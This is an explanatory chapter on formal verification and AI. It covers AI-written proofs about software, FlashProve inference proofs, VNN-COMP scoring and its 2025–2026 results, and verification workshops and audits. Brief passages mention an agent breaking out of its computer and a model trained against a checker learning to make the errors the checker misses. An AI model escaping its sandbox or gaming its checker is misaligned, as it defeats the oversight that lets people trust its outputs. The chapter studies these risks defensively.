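The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина, in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, lists several. In one, a counter could fall too low and make a decompression program write outside its memory. A fault in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, a combination that random testing is unlikely to try. Another bug was in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files.

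The guarantee has several limits, most of which Anthropic states. It covers programs that do one thing at a time on a modelled RISC-V computer with a fixed amount of memory. Where Claude repaired a library, it covers only the repaired version, so it does not protect anyone still running the old one. Most laptops and phones use other processors, and the same source code compiles into different instructions for them. The proof is good evidence that those versions are also free of these faults, but it does not guarantee it.

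Lim and colleagues raise a more serious objection. A harness usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order, and the proof covers only that order. Their example is an invented library that reads data in pieces. It should limit each request to the number of bytes remaining, but it mistakenly uses the total number of bytes. The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. Before the first read, the remaining bytes equal the total, so the harness never crashes and the proof succeeds. But if another program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. An attacker might use such a fault to read secrets from memory.

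The example shows that a library could pass the proof and still have this fault, but it is not evidence that any of the 123 libraries does. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that use the input to choose which functions to call and in what order, leaving out sequences that break the library's rules. A proof would then cover every program that uses the library correctly. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge to others. These proofs will be harder because they have to cover call sequences of any length.

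"Never crashes" is also an unusually convenient property because it can be stated the same way for every program. A decompression program can satisfy it and still produce the wrong file, although some harnesses also test whether compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original.

### The software and hardware that run a model

An AI company's servers depend on processors, operating systems and encryption, and AI agents have recently helped to prove richer properties of all three.

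In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a proof about the encryption library of the messaging app Signal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, Gemini agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, most of them to show that the compiled code matches its specification. The agents also drafted the specifications and flagged 1 per cent of the code for people to review.

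*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof for xv6, a small operating system used mainly for teaching. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the system's own code. While working on the proof, the researchers found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the mathematical model of the RISC-V processor. The bug in the processor model is a particular concern because the proof assumes that model is correct.

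*Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) verifies a processor design that runs instructions out of order to save time. It proves that, for any number of cores, programs get only results allowed by a simpler specification that runs instructions in order. Claude and Codex agents wrote most of the proof, but the researchers had to approve any change to the design or the specification.

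None of these systems is a graphics processor or the software that serves a language model to customers. A proof about one layer also depends on the layers beneath it. Help Net Security reports that Claude found a flaw in Caliptra, a component that checks a chip's built-in software before the chip runs it. The flaw could have let unchecked software through, and a proof about the operating system above would not have ruled it out.

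Another kind of proof shows which model a server ran. A customer of an AI company cannot see what produces the reply to a prompt. The company could substitute a cheaper model, or an intruder could alter the text. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a possible remedy. The company publishes a *commitment*, a kind of cryptographic fingerprint that binds it to a particular set of model weights. It then sends each reply with a proof that those weights produced the reply.

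Anthropic and its partners tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and a customer can check it in about 17 seconds. When producing proofs, the system handles about 1/72 as much work per graphics processor as ordinary serving software. The team proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, but the team does not guarantee that the Lean version, the paper and the running code all match.

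FlashProve could make certificates about models more useful by letting a customer check that a reply came from the same weights an evaluator had certified with BEAVER. But FlashProve's proof would be valid even if the reply were harmful.

A June 2026 report by RAND, an American research institute, examined whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs", in the words of Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper by researchers from RAND, the security company Irregular and other organisations, gathered the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists. The group ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, just behind tamper-proof hardware for storing a model's weights, and did not include it among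 the six areas it considered most cost-effective.

Gekker and colleagues use "formal verification" to mean mechanisms that provably prevent specific dangerous actions by an AI system, such as sending data out without permission. One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that could profit from this recommendation. The paper discloses the conflict, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. Ninth place suggests that interest extends beyond people who build verifiers, though it is not a strong endorsement.

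Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex, now runs a start-up that aims to verify software with AI.

### From "the code is verified" to "the AI is safe"

The proof about the encryption library would not prevent somebody from adding the wrong person to a group chat, or spyware from reading messages on an unlocked phone, though Tom's Hardware sums up the result as "meaning Signal is safe". Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is enthusiastic about AI-written proofs but gets little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people mean many different things by the term.

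The same mistake is easy to make about AI. The program that runs a language model is ordinary software, and engineers could in principle verify all of it. But the program computes whatever the weights determine, so if the weights lead to a wrong answer, a correct program will output that answer. A chatbot could tell a patient to take ten times the right dose of a drug even if its processor and operating system were verified and a valid proof showed that the advertised model generated the advice.

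Verified infrastructure can still prevent some serious harms. It can make it harder for thieves to steal a model's weights, for a malicious image file to take over a server, or for an AI agent to break out of the computer it runs on. These protections don't require anyone to understand the model, which helps to explain why ARIA moved its programme towards cybersecurity.

A proof guarantees only the property that was proved. Suppose engineers prove that an agent can send data out of a company only by email. The agent can still email the customer database to a stranger. The engineers could prove a stricter property, that the agent can email only the company's staff. That would prevent this leak, but it would also prevent the agent from answering customers.

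## How competitions decide what counts as verified

Two research groups that report their verifiers can handle image classifiers may have tested them on different networks, images and computers. Since 2020, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has held an annual contest in which such groups work on the same problems. In practice, its rules now also determine what the field accepts as a proof.

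### From a file to a score

A problem in the contest consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A *benchmark* is a set of related problems. Each network comes as an ONNX file, which lists its layers and weights. The property comes as a VNN-LIB file, which describes what a counterexample would look like. For the network y = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2) and the property y ≤ 2.5, the conditions would be

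−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 and y > 2.5

A verifier returns "unsat" if no input meets all the conditions, which means the property holds. It returns "sat" if some input does, and it must supply that input.

The contest takes about five months. For 2026, Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, invited entries in February and promised results in Lisbon in July. In between, the contest goes through these steps:

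1. Researchers and companies propose benchmarks. VNN-COMP asks them to include a program that generates problems from a random seed, for example by picking new images.
2. The teams entering verifiers vote on the benchmarks. Those with votes from at least half the teams go into the regular track, which decides the main ranking. Any others with at least one vote go into an extended track.
3. Each team submits its verifier and fixes its settings before the organisers publish the final problems.
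4. The organisers run every verifier on rented Amazon servers. Teams choose among three machines of equal cost, one with many processor cores and two with fewer cores and a graphics processor.
5. Each problem has a time limit set by the benchmark's proposer. The limits for one benchmark may add up to at most six hours, so 100 problems get 3.6 minutes each.

A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, a wrong one costs 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. Suppose a verifier guesses and is right with probability p. The guess gains points on average if

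10p − 150(1 − p) > 0

which means p above about 94 per cent. That is a low standard for something called a proof, and the contest's actual standard is lower still, because a false "holds" costs nothing unless somebody refutes it.

The organisers then scale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark gets 100 and any negative total becomes zero. This makes the penalty for a wrong answer uneven across benchmarks. In 2025, the verifier CORA solved 11 of the 12 problems in one small benchmark and got the other wrong, so it scored zero. On a benchmark with 1,080 problems, one wrong answer lowered its score by about 1.5 points.

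### Contradictory answers in 2025

Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew. The regular track had 16 benchmarks and the extended track nine, with networks ranging from a few hundred weights to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the regular track's problems, or about 95 per cent.

This table compares the seven verifiers ranked in 2025 with their results in 2026, and adds Vibecheck, a strong newcomer:

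| Verifier | 2025 score (of 1,600) | 2025 solved | 2026 score (of 2,400) | 2026 solved | 2026 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,567 | 2,575 | 2,344 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,279 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228 | 2,092 | 1,814 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430 | 2,437 | 1,726 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 796 | 1,101 | 1,150 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 987 | 1,872 | 1,056 | 1,776 | 1 |
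| nnenum | 740 | 1,596 | 489 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 593 | 1,439 | 451 | 559 | 2 |

When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must supply it. The organisers run the network on that input and accept the counterexample if the output violates the property. This rule is sensible because anyone can check a counterexample quickly, whereas most verifiers produce no certificate that would let others check a proof.

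In 2025, the organisers found that, because of rounding errors, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two sets of results, a main one with no tolerance for numerical error and another that allowed a difference of up to one millionth.

The main results contain contradictions. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, NNV earned points for proofs on 190 of 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN earned points for counterexamples on 29, so the two tools must have earned points for opposite answers on at least 19 problems. With the small tolerance, NNV's count of wrong answers rose from 0 to 19, and NNV dropped from fifth place to sixth. One possible cause is that NNV uses conformal prediction for some larger networks, which its developers say gives only probabilistic guarantees.

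SobolBox, a more extreme case, searches for counterexamples by sampling and may report that the property holds when it finds none. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. SobolBox received points for 795 "proofs", at least 362 of which contradicted a counterexample that had also earned points. With the small tolerance, its wrong answers rose from 55 to 437. It finished last either way, but its count of solved problems in the main results is a poor measure of what it proved.

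For 2026, the organisers fixed the software that replays counterexamples and stopped allowing any tolerance on the input. If the output clearly breaks the property, the counterexample earns points, and any verifier that reported a proof loses 150. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but does not count against a proof. For example, suppose a counterexample should make "speed limit" score at least as high as "stop", but in the replay "speed limit" scores 0.00005 lower. The verifier that found the counterexample and one that reported a proof can then both get 10 points, even though their answers contradict each other. The organisers call this a compromise, and it avoids penalising verifiers for rounding differences.

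### The results in Lisbon

Eleven teams submitted 13 verifiers in 2026, and the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The organisers presented the results on 24 July. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 94 per cent of the problems. Almost a third of the problems came from the sentence classifiers, which have only about 4,000 weights each. α,β-CROWN solved 91 per cent of the rest.

Vibecheck came second with no wrong answers, and it also finished second in the extended track. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Writing a competitive verifier used to take years of specialised work, so this result suggests many more groups could soon enter.

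NeuralSAT got 963 of the sentence problems right and 86 wrong, which gave it a negative total and a score of zero on that benchmark. If it had returned "unknown" for those 86, it would have scored 89 on the benchmark and finished third overall instead of fourth.

The penalty also applies to mistakes unrelated to reasoning. David Shriver, who had no institutional affiliation, entered an early version of a verifier called Agate. A last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples made them invalid. The organisers counted 955 wrong answers, and Agate scored zero despite 254 correct proofs. This is harsh on a newcomer, but a user who receives an invalid counterexample can't tell whether the error came from the search or the file.

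### When nobody knows the right answer

The organisers accept a verifier's reported proof unless someone finds a counterexample. The 2026 results for vision transformers show the weakness of this rule. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems and received the full 100 points, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and received 61.5.

ACT may be right, but the benchmark's designers had removed the problems for which a search found counterexamples, so a verifier that always answered "holds" would have run little risk of being shown wrong. The designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. Elsewhere in the contest, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as wrong, which is a reason to check the 200 proofs before relying on them.

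For some benchmarks, the designers know the answers in advance. These include the logic puzzles and SoundnessBench, which contains hidden counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench, and α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer in the 2026 regular track was on that benchmark. Such tests are valuable, but passing them does not prove that a verifier is sound on other networks.

The organisers do not yet base scores on the known answers, though Ladner and colleagues say they will explore this. In the longer term, they want to require a certificate for every proof. That would settle the dispute over ACT's 200 answers without anyone having to find a counterexample, but it would also exclude verifiers that cannot yet produce certificates, including some of the fastest.

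### Progress since 2020

In 2020, VNN-COMP had no common file formats or hardware. The organisers introduced both in 2021, when 12 teams took part (Bak, Liu and Johnson, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, 2021). In 2022 they added a standard format for counterexamples and automated installing and running the verifiers. According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), the networks and specifications became larger and more complex every year from 2020 to 2022. Part of the progress since the first contest is that outsiders can now install several verifiers and run them on the same files.

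The verifiers have also become much faster. In 2017, Reluplex took about four and a half days on one ACAS Xu property and timed out on some networks. In 2026, PyRAT proved the property for all 45 networks in under three seconds each, using a modern graphics processor. Three verifiers settled all 186 of the ACAS Xu problems.

Verifiers have also made progress on larger networks. On the two CIFAR-100 networks, α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 problems in 2025 and 160 in 2026, although the two years used different images. It also proved all 18 properties set for the much larger VGG-16, but the properties that let only one pixel change are far easier to prove than one would expect from the network's size.

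Scores from different years are not directly comparable, because the benchmarks, votes and rules change. The organisers have proposed a fixed set of benchmarks for tracking progress, but had not introduced one by 2026.

### A friendly contest for controllers

ARCH-COMP is a set of contests on verifying systems that change over time. Its category for neural controllers covers a network together with the physical system it controls, as in the cruise-control problem. In another problem, a network with 500 hidden units must steer a small vehicle into a target region within ten seconds from any starting point in a given box.

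Sasaki and colleagues describe the contest as friendly and meant to survey what verifiers can do rather than rank them. In 2026, four verifiers (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) worked on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. The participants choose the benchmarks in an open online forum, and concede that the compromises they reach may favour some verifiers. The verifiers all run on the same hardware, and the code is public.

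There is good reason not to rank the verifiers, because they do not all solve the same problem. In the cruise-control benchmark, the network issues a new command every tenth of a second. But immrax can only handle a network that responds continuously, so it analyzes a slightly different system, and a proof for one system does not automatically apply to the other.

Counterexamples are also harder to check for controllers. In VNN-COMP, the organisers only have to run the network once. For a controller, they would have to simulate several seconds of motion, and an ordinary simulation introduces small errors at every step. When a simulated run breaks a property, CORA's developers therefore confirm the failure with reachability analysis, which accounts for those errors.

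In a friendly contest, developers have less reason to risk submitting a doubtful answer, but they are also under less pressure to find each other's mistakes. The results also give engineers no simple way to choose a verifier.

### Do the benchmarks reward the wrong things?

The main criticism of VNN-COMP is that its benchmarks favour small networks and properties that are easy to write down. The benchmark designers' descriptions support this criticism. About half of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 test whether a network gives the same label when the input changes slightly. One of them covers movements of a robot's camera, but only over distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another is based on YOLO, a well-known object-detection system, but its designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one.

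The file format and the limits of verifiers have also shaped the problems. A benchmark about an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway needed a property that relates the network's output to its input. The old version of VNN-LIB could not express this, so the designers added connections that copied the inputs to the output. In a database benchmark, one large network replaced a tree of small ones because verifiers could not handle the switch between them. The resulting proofs are about the modified networks rather than the originals.

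For the sentence classifiers, the verifier checks only a small network that sorts numbers into two classes. The language model that turns each sentence into those numbers is outside the proof, so the verified part is less like today's AI than "sentence classifier" suggests. The verifier must cover every point in a box of numbers around the rewordings of a sentence, and in 2026 the property failed for 662 of the 1,080 boxes.

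Critics can also argue that developers tune their verifiers to the contest. Random seeds stop a team from preparing for particular images, but the team usually knows the networks in advance. NNV's developers say they tailor their method to each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate version for reproducing its contest results and tells users to choose the main version for anything else. But NeuralSAT came second in 2025, and its developers say they do no tuning, so tuning is not essential for a high place.

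Some of the people who run the contest or propose its benchmarks also build verifiers that compete in it. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. One of the contest's two general chairs, Bak, co-wrote Vibecheck, and the other is on the teams behind NNV and another entry. The field is small, so the people who know enough to run the contest are often the ones building verifiers. The organisers publish the problems, scoring programs and results, and since 2026 they have also published the evaluation software, so outsiders can check for favouritism.

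Several of the organisers' changes address the criticism about easy problems. In 2026, the teams voted seven of the previous year's nine extended benchmarks into the regular track, including the vision transformers, the power grid and VGG-16. A benchmark called Relusplitter rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, contributed 60 difficult problems from image classifiers trained to be robust, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds each. In the contest, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, more than any other verifier.

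Kaulen also entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. It solved 46 per cent of the regular problems, including 149 of 150 on malware classification. A benchmark this easy no longer separates good verifiers from mediocre ones, but it still counts as much in the ranking as any other.

The new file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, removes some of the restrictions on properties by allowing nonlinear conditions and properties that involve several networks. Matthew Daggitt announced it on the mailing list vnn-list in December 2025. Every regular benchmark in 2026 came with a version in the new format, and four new benchmarks in the extended track used only that format. One of the four tests the ACAS Xu networks for *monotonicity*, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input rises. Verifiers found counterexamples to all 50 of its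 properties.

These changes make the contest harder and its properties more varied, but it is still far from covering the largest AI systems in use. The organisers have listed reducing tuning as an idea but have not yet done it. Harder benchmarks have made the remaining gaps easier to see. Of the 45 properties in the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, and no verifier proved any of them.

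## Workshops and conferences on verified AI

The organisers of VNN-COMP announce its results at the International Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), one of several meetings with "AI" and "verification" in their titles. People at these meetings use "AI verification" in three senses:

- proving what a learned system does, for example that a network keeps its label for a photograph when the pixels change slightly
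- using AI to write proofs, usually about ordinary software, for example that an image decoder never crashes
- letting outsiders check a developer's claims, for example that customers get the same model that an auditor tested

Success in one sense implies little about the others.

### From FoMLAS to SAIV

SAIV succeeded two workshops in 2024 and still meets alongside Computer Aided Verification (CAV), a leading formal-methods conference. *Editor's Preface* (Amir, Isac and colleagues, 2023) traces one of them, Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems (FoMLAS), back to 2018. FoMLAS also took place alongside CAV every year, and it grew to two days in 2022. The other, WOLVERINE, concentrated on open problems. At WOLVERINE (2022), a keynote and three short talks came before an hour of round tables, with one of the speakers at each.

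The 2026 symposium in Lisbon was the ninth counting from the 2018 FoMLAS workshop, or the third counting from 2024, when the meeting took its present name. SAIV's *2nd CfP* (2026), a call for papers, announced it as the ninth, while the proceedings, SAIV's *AI Verification* (2026), number it as the third. Giacobbe and Lukina (2026), in *Preface*, introduce the 2025 meeting as the eighth, although the volume's title includes "Second International Symposium".

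| Year | Name and place | Counting from 2018 | Counting from 2024 | Papers in the proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | FoMLAS, Paris | 6th | – | 6, plus a tutorial |
| 2024 | SAIV, Montreal | 7th | 1st | 9 |
| 2025 | SAIV, Zagreb | 8th | 2nd | 13, plus 4 from VNN-COMP |
| 2026 | SAIV, Lisbon | 9th | 3rd | 17, plus 4 from VNN-COMP |

The proceedings have grown every year, but the symposium is still small. In 2026 it accepted 17 full papers and 4 competition papers from 34 submissions.

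Much of the work at SAIV aims to prove something about one network over a stated set of inputs, which is the kind of guarantee VNN-COMP scores. The organisers also invite papers on testing, explanation and statistical methods. One of the nine papers in 2024 analysed the errors in a common way of explaining a model's predictions. A paper accepted at SAIV therefore may not contain a proof, and readers still have to check how much certainty it offers.

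SAIV's organisers have made it easy for outsiders to take part. They accept presentations of work published elsewhere, and their 2026 call explains that this is because papers on the subject are scattered across many conferences. That year CAV was part of FLoC, a gathering of logic conferences, and SAIV added a track for people who had submitted work to CAV or to three related conferences, IJCAR, KR and SAT, with a deadline five weeks after the main one. A logician who had never worked on neural networks could bring an existing paper to SAIV.

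### The machine-learning workshops

Machine-learning researchers held their own meetings on the subject at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2022 and 2023. The 2022 workshop programme lists 23 papers and six invited talks. The announcement for the 2023 meeting, the *2nd Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning*, lists eight invited speakers and ten organisers.

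The organisers of these workshops accepted a wider range of guarantees than a contest for verifiers could. The 2022 programme included a paper on sound and complete verification of one type of network and two on randomized smoothing, which gives a statistical guarantee. One of the smoothing papers dealt with rounding errors. ICML's *Poster Session* for the afternoon of the 2023 workshop lists a method for estimating local robustness efficiently, and another described as giving "(Almost) Provable Error Bounds" when the data change. The word "almost" is an appropriate caution, because an estimate without a stated bound on its error isn't a guarantee.

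The series then seems to have stopped. WFVML (2024) proposes a further workshop at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, in December 2024, but there is no sign that it took place. The organisers had changed the title from formal verification *of* machine learning to formal verification *and* machine learning, to include AI that helps to verify ordinary software. They wanted to bring together researchers from both areas because people who go to different conferences rarely meet.

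VerifAI, a new workshop on the wider subject, was held at ICLR in April 2025. ICLR's *VerifAI* programme for that workshop has 27 papers, and the programme for the April 2026 workshop, which Lee and colleagues organised, has 33. The first workshop's *Call for Papers* covered how AI can help with formal methods and how formal methods can help with AI. Its section on "AI as verifiers" invited work on probabilistic methods that give "soft assurances" where hard guarantees are too difficult.

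A soft assurance can be useful. Suppose a language model gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong, and a second model checks each answer, passing all the right ones and catching 95 per cent of the wrong ones. Users then see 81 answers, one of which is wrong, so the error rate in what they see falls from 20 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

But the 95 per cent figure is based on past mistakes. If the developer then trains the first model to satisfy the checker, the model may learn to make the mistakes that the checker misses. A correct proof checker doesn't have this weakness. Calling both "verifiers" hides a large difference in what a user can rely on.

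### How the balance has moved

The 2022 and 2023 programmes are almost entirely about checking learned systems. Going by their titles, all 23 papers at the 2022 ICML workshop and all 11 posters in the 2023 afternoon session are about the behaviour or training of learned models, and none is about using AI to write proofs about other software. The closest is M. Pawan Kumar's invited talk in 2022, on using neural networks to help verify neural networks.

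A minority of the work at SAIV is about AI that helps with proofs. Of the nine papers listed in *1st International Symposium on AI Verification 2024* (2024), seven check, repair or explain learned systems. The other two use AI for verification, one to solve logical constraints that arise in checking programs and one to generate code that a verifier can check. The topics in SAIV's calls suggest that its focus has changed little since. Two of the eight topics in SAIV (2024) were plainly about AI that helps to write programs or proofs, as were two of the 11 in 2026.

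The balance has shifted mainly because people have started new meetings. VerifAI's special theme in 2025 was language models that write code. In May 2026, researchers from the Czech Academy of Sciences, Aalborg University and TU Delft launched a workshop called AI, Proof and Verification (AIPV) in Tokyo, alongside FM, another formal-methods conference. Its call for contributions, AIPV (2026), lists six topics, including AI for theorem proving, AI for verification, and translation between informal and formal statements, but none mentions checking a trained network.

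AIPV's organisers started from the premise that language models are poor at rigorous reasoning. That premise now looks out of date, because models have since written very long proofs that a checker accepted, including the proof about Signal's encryption library. The organisers also argue on the workshop's website that the gap between the AI and logic communities is cultural as well as technical, and this argument still holds. The two communities differ over how to judge results, what makes a good benchmark, where to publish and how much rigour to expect. A machine-learning reviewer may want to see a method improve average scores on a large benchmark, whereas a formal-methods reviewer may reject the same method because it wrongly labelled a single case "verified".

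This shift makes the number of "AI verification" events a poor measure of how much researchers can prove about AI. A workshop could double in size because language models have become good at writing proofs about file formats, even if nobody has learned anything new about language models. Using AI to write proofs and proving things about AI do share tools, and the gatekeeper design combines them. AI can also help with proofs about networks, as it did with Murray's certifier.

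### The Guaranteed Safe AI seminars

AI safety researchers came to the subject with the broader question of how to bound the harm an advanced system could do. In April 2024, a one-day workshop in Berkeley brought together scientists behind what became Guaranteed Safe AI. *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* (2024) reports that the meeting resulted in the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues.

A monthly online seminar started the same month, at first under the name of provable AI safety. According to Horizon Events' *Announcing the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars* (2024), the organisers renamed it because the new name better described the range of topics. Each session lasts an hour, half of it for discussion. The seminar uses the position paper's standard for a guarantee, a quantitative claim that holds relative to a world model, but speakers interpret it loosely. Lummis's *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars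 2024 review* (2024) lists eight sessions, including Louis Jaburi on compact proofs about small transformers, Yoshua Bengio on safety bounds, and a proposal for building AI systems out of readable code.

Judging by their titles, none of those eight sessions was mainly about AI that writes proofs. By March 2026 the series had taken up that subject too. In *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, Lummis (2026) announced a talk by Theodore Ehrenborg on two benchmarks for AI-assisted software verification, one of which has 7,141 problems in Lean. Two months later the series returned to checking models with Gagandeep Singh's talk on certifying their behaviour.

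The seminars have run on very little money. They received $6,000 in 2024, enough for six months, and nothing in the 12 months before the organiser, Orpheus Lummis, asked for donations for 2026 on Manifund, a website for funding projects. With $10,000, Lummis could commit to a seminar every month, but the series would continue only sporadically without any money. The request, *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2026*, reports 15 to 25 live participants at each session, about 260 subscribers and between 80 and 200 views of each recording within 90 days.

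Having a single organiser is also a risk. The series stopped for two months in 2024 because Lummis had an accident. A debate between supporters and critics has also been delayed. The organisers said in 2024 that they wanted to hold one, planned it for 2025, and then listed it among their goals for 2026. Such a debate might have done more for the field than another talk by a supporter, since the main dispute about Guaranteed Safe AI is whether good enough world models are possible.

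One supporter on Manifund, a scientist who had moved into AI safety from another field, called small seminar series a crucial opportunity for people in that position to meet others and present their work. The supporter also said that the best-known AI safety training programmes give little attention to guarantees.

Some of this community has since changed its vocabulary. Quinn Dougherty renamed the newsletter *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025). Dougherty still likes the position paper but finds its vision "very scifi", and sees more to gain from easier and less controversial work on security. Dougherty also objects that "guarantee" does not suggest "swiss cheese", the usual image in safety engineering for several imperfect layers of defence with holes in different places. The objection is fair about how people hear the word, but a guarantee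 with explicit assumptions can be one of those layers. ARIA moved its programme towards cybersecurity at about the same time, for similar reasons.

### Letting outsiders check a developer's claims

Dougherty's newsletter also points to a different use of "verification". Researchers who study AI treaties use the word as arms inspectors do, to mean checking that a country has kept an agreement, with computer chips in place of enriched uranium. A similar problem arises within a country when an auditor wants to know whether a company's public model is the one the auditor tested.

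In May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held the Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD) workshop on this problem in San Francisco. It took place alongside IEEE S&P, a major computer-security conference. Over 100 researchers and engineers attended, according to FAR.AI's report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

The difficulty is that both sides have secrets. A developer doesn't want to hand over a model's weights, and an auditor may not want to reveal the test questions, some of which could be classified. Koen van der Veen of OpenMined described audits in which neither has to. Other speakers and discussion groups covered several ways of producing evidence, each of which requires the outsider to trust something:

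| Method | What it can show | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | The expected program and model are running in a protected, encrypted part of the chip | The chip's maker, its handling of secret keys, and protection against physical tampering |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A reply came from a particular set of weights, which stay secret | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof |
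| Recomputation | Running the model again on a recorded prompt gives the recorded reply | The completeness of the record |
| Power sensors | Roughly what kind of work the chips are doing | The sensors and their installation |

Recomputation shows how such evidence works. Suppose a company secretly answers 1 per cent of its customers' prompts with a cheaper model. An auditor picks 300 recorded replies at random and recomputes them with the approved model. The chance that all 300 came from the approved model is

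0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the auditor has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one substituted reply. This is the rule of three again, and it has the same weakness, because it assumes that the sample comes from all the replies. A company that left the substituted replies out of the record would never fail the test. One of the discussion groups at AViD was about how to keep such records securely and completely.

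The auditor also needs the approved model to give the same reply twice. The rounding differences that complicate robustness proofs can change a word in a reply, which could make an honest company look dishonest. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype meant to overcome this problem.

No method in the table was ready for every use. Current confidential computing does not suit the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. Zero-knowledge proofs used to take many orders of magnitude more computing than generating the replies, although the gap has narrowed quickly, as Anthropic's FlashProve shows. Power sensors give only a coarse picture, which can be an advantage between rival countries because it reveals fewer commercial secrets.

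A guarantee at AViD therefore differs from one at SAIV mainly in its assumptions. A robustness proof usually covers hostile inputs but assumes that whoever runs the network is honest. At AViD, the operator may be the adversary. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) lists questions about companies that fake measurements or conceal large training runs. As with FlashProve, the evidence can show which model ran, but not that it behaves well.

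Ordinary formal verification supports this work. Adam Chlipala of MIT argued that making proofs easier to produce could remove flaws from the software and hardware that checking depends on. For example, if a government lets inspectors install a sensor in its data centre, it will want strong assurance that the sensor sends out only power readings. AI that writes proofs could make that assurance practical, so two of the three senses of "AI verification" overlap in practice.

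AViD also gave participants ways to continue their work. The organisers offered research grants with an application deadline three weeks after the workshop. Their report also advertises a week-long hackathon in Cambridge, an incubator for new organisations, and jobs building prototypes at RAND and two companies. These are only opportunities so far, but a researcher who left the workshop with an idea had several places to apply for money, which participants in the Guaranteed Safe AI seminars largely lacked. The organisers put the talks online, but participants could not attribute remarks made in the private discussions, which may have helped people speak frankly.

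### Software Verification in Lean

People in AI safety also backed Software Verification in Lean, a meeting held on 20 April 2026 at INRIA, the French computing institute, in Paris. The organisers came from INRIA, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the group that develops Lean. Beneficial AI Foundation's *Software Verification in Lean 2026* (2026) lists five talks, the first by Max Tegmark with members of the foundation. Going by the titles and summaries, two talks dealt with cryptographic software, and AI came up as a help in writing proofs, but none was about verifying a neural network.

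Speakers at this workshop had the strictest idea of a guarantee among the three groups. They meant a proof about actual code that Lean's kernel has checked. Such a proof doesn't show whether the specification is right, and Derek Sorensen devoted a talk to that problem, asking what an ideal specification would be and how to evaluate one.

The workshop led directly to joint work. During the same week, Signal, the foundation and Lean's developers announced a challenge, Signal Shot. It aims to verify the Signal protocol and the code that implements it (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). Two days after the workshop, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *Software Verification in Lean* that the security company Cryspen intended to contribute its tools, together with the team behind another verification tool, Aeneas. A hackathon accompanied the workshop.

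Seven months later, Google DeepMind reported its Lean proof about Signal's encryption library. The workshop may not have influenced the proof, but much the same target had already been made public in the challenge. A shared problem like this plays part of the role in software verification that VNN-COMP plays in neural network verification.

Researchers are also building shared libraries. Slides by Lean (2026) describe CSLib, which its creators want to make a common foundation for teaching and for new verification projects, including those that use AI. With a shared library, each team doesn't have to define the same basic concepts again, and the library may stay in use after the workshops end.

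### Recurring meetings and one-off events

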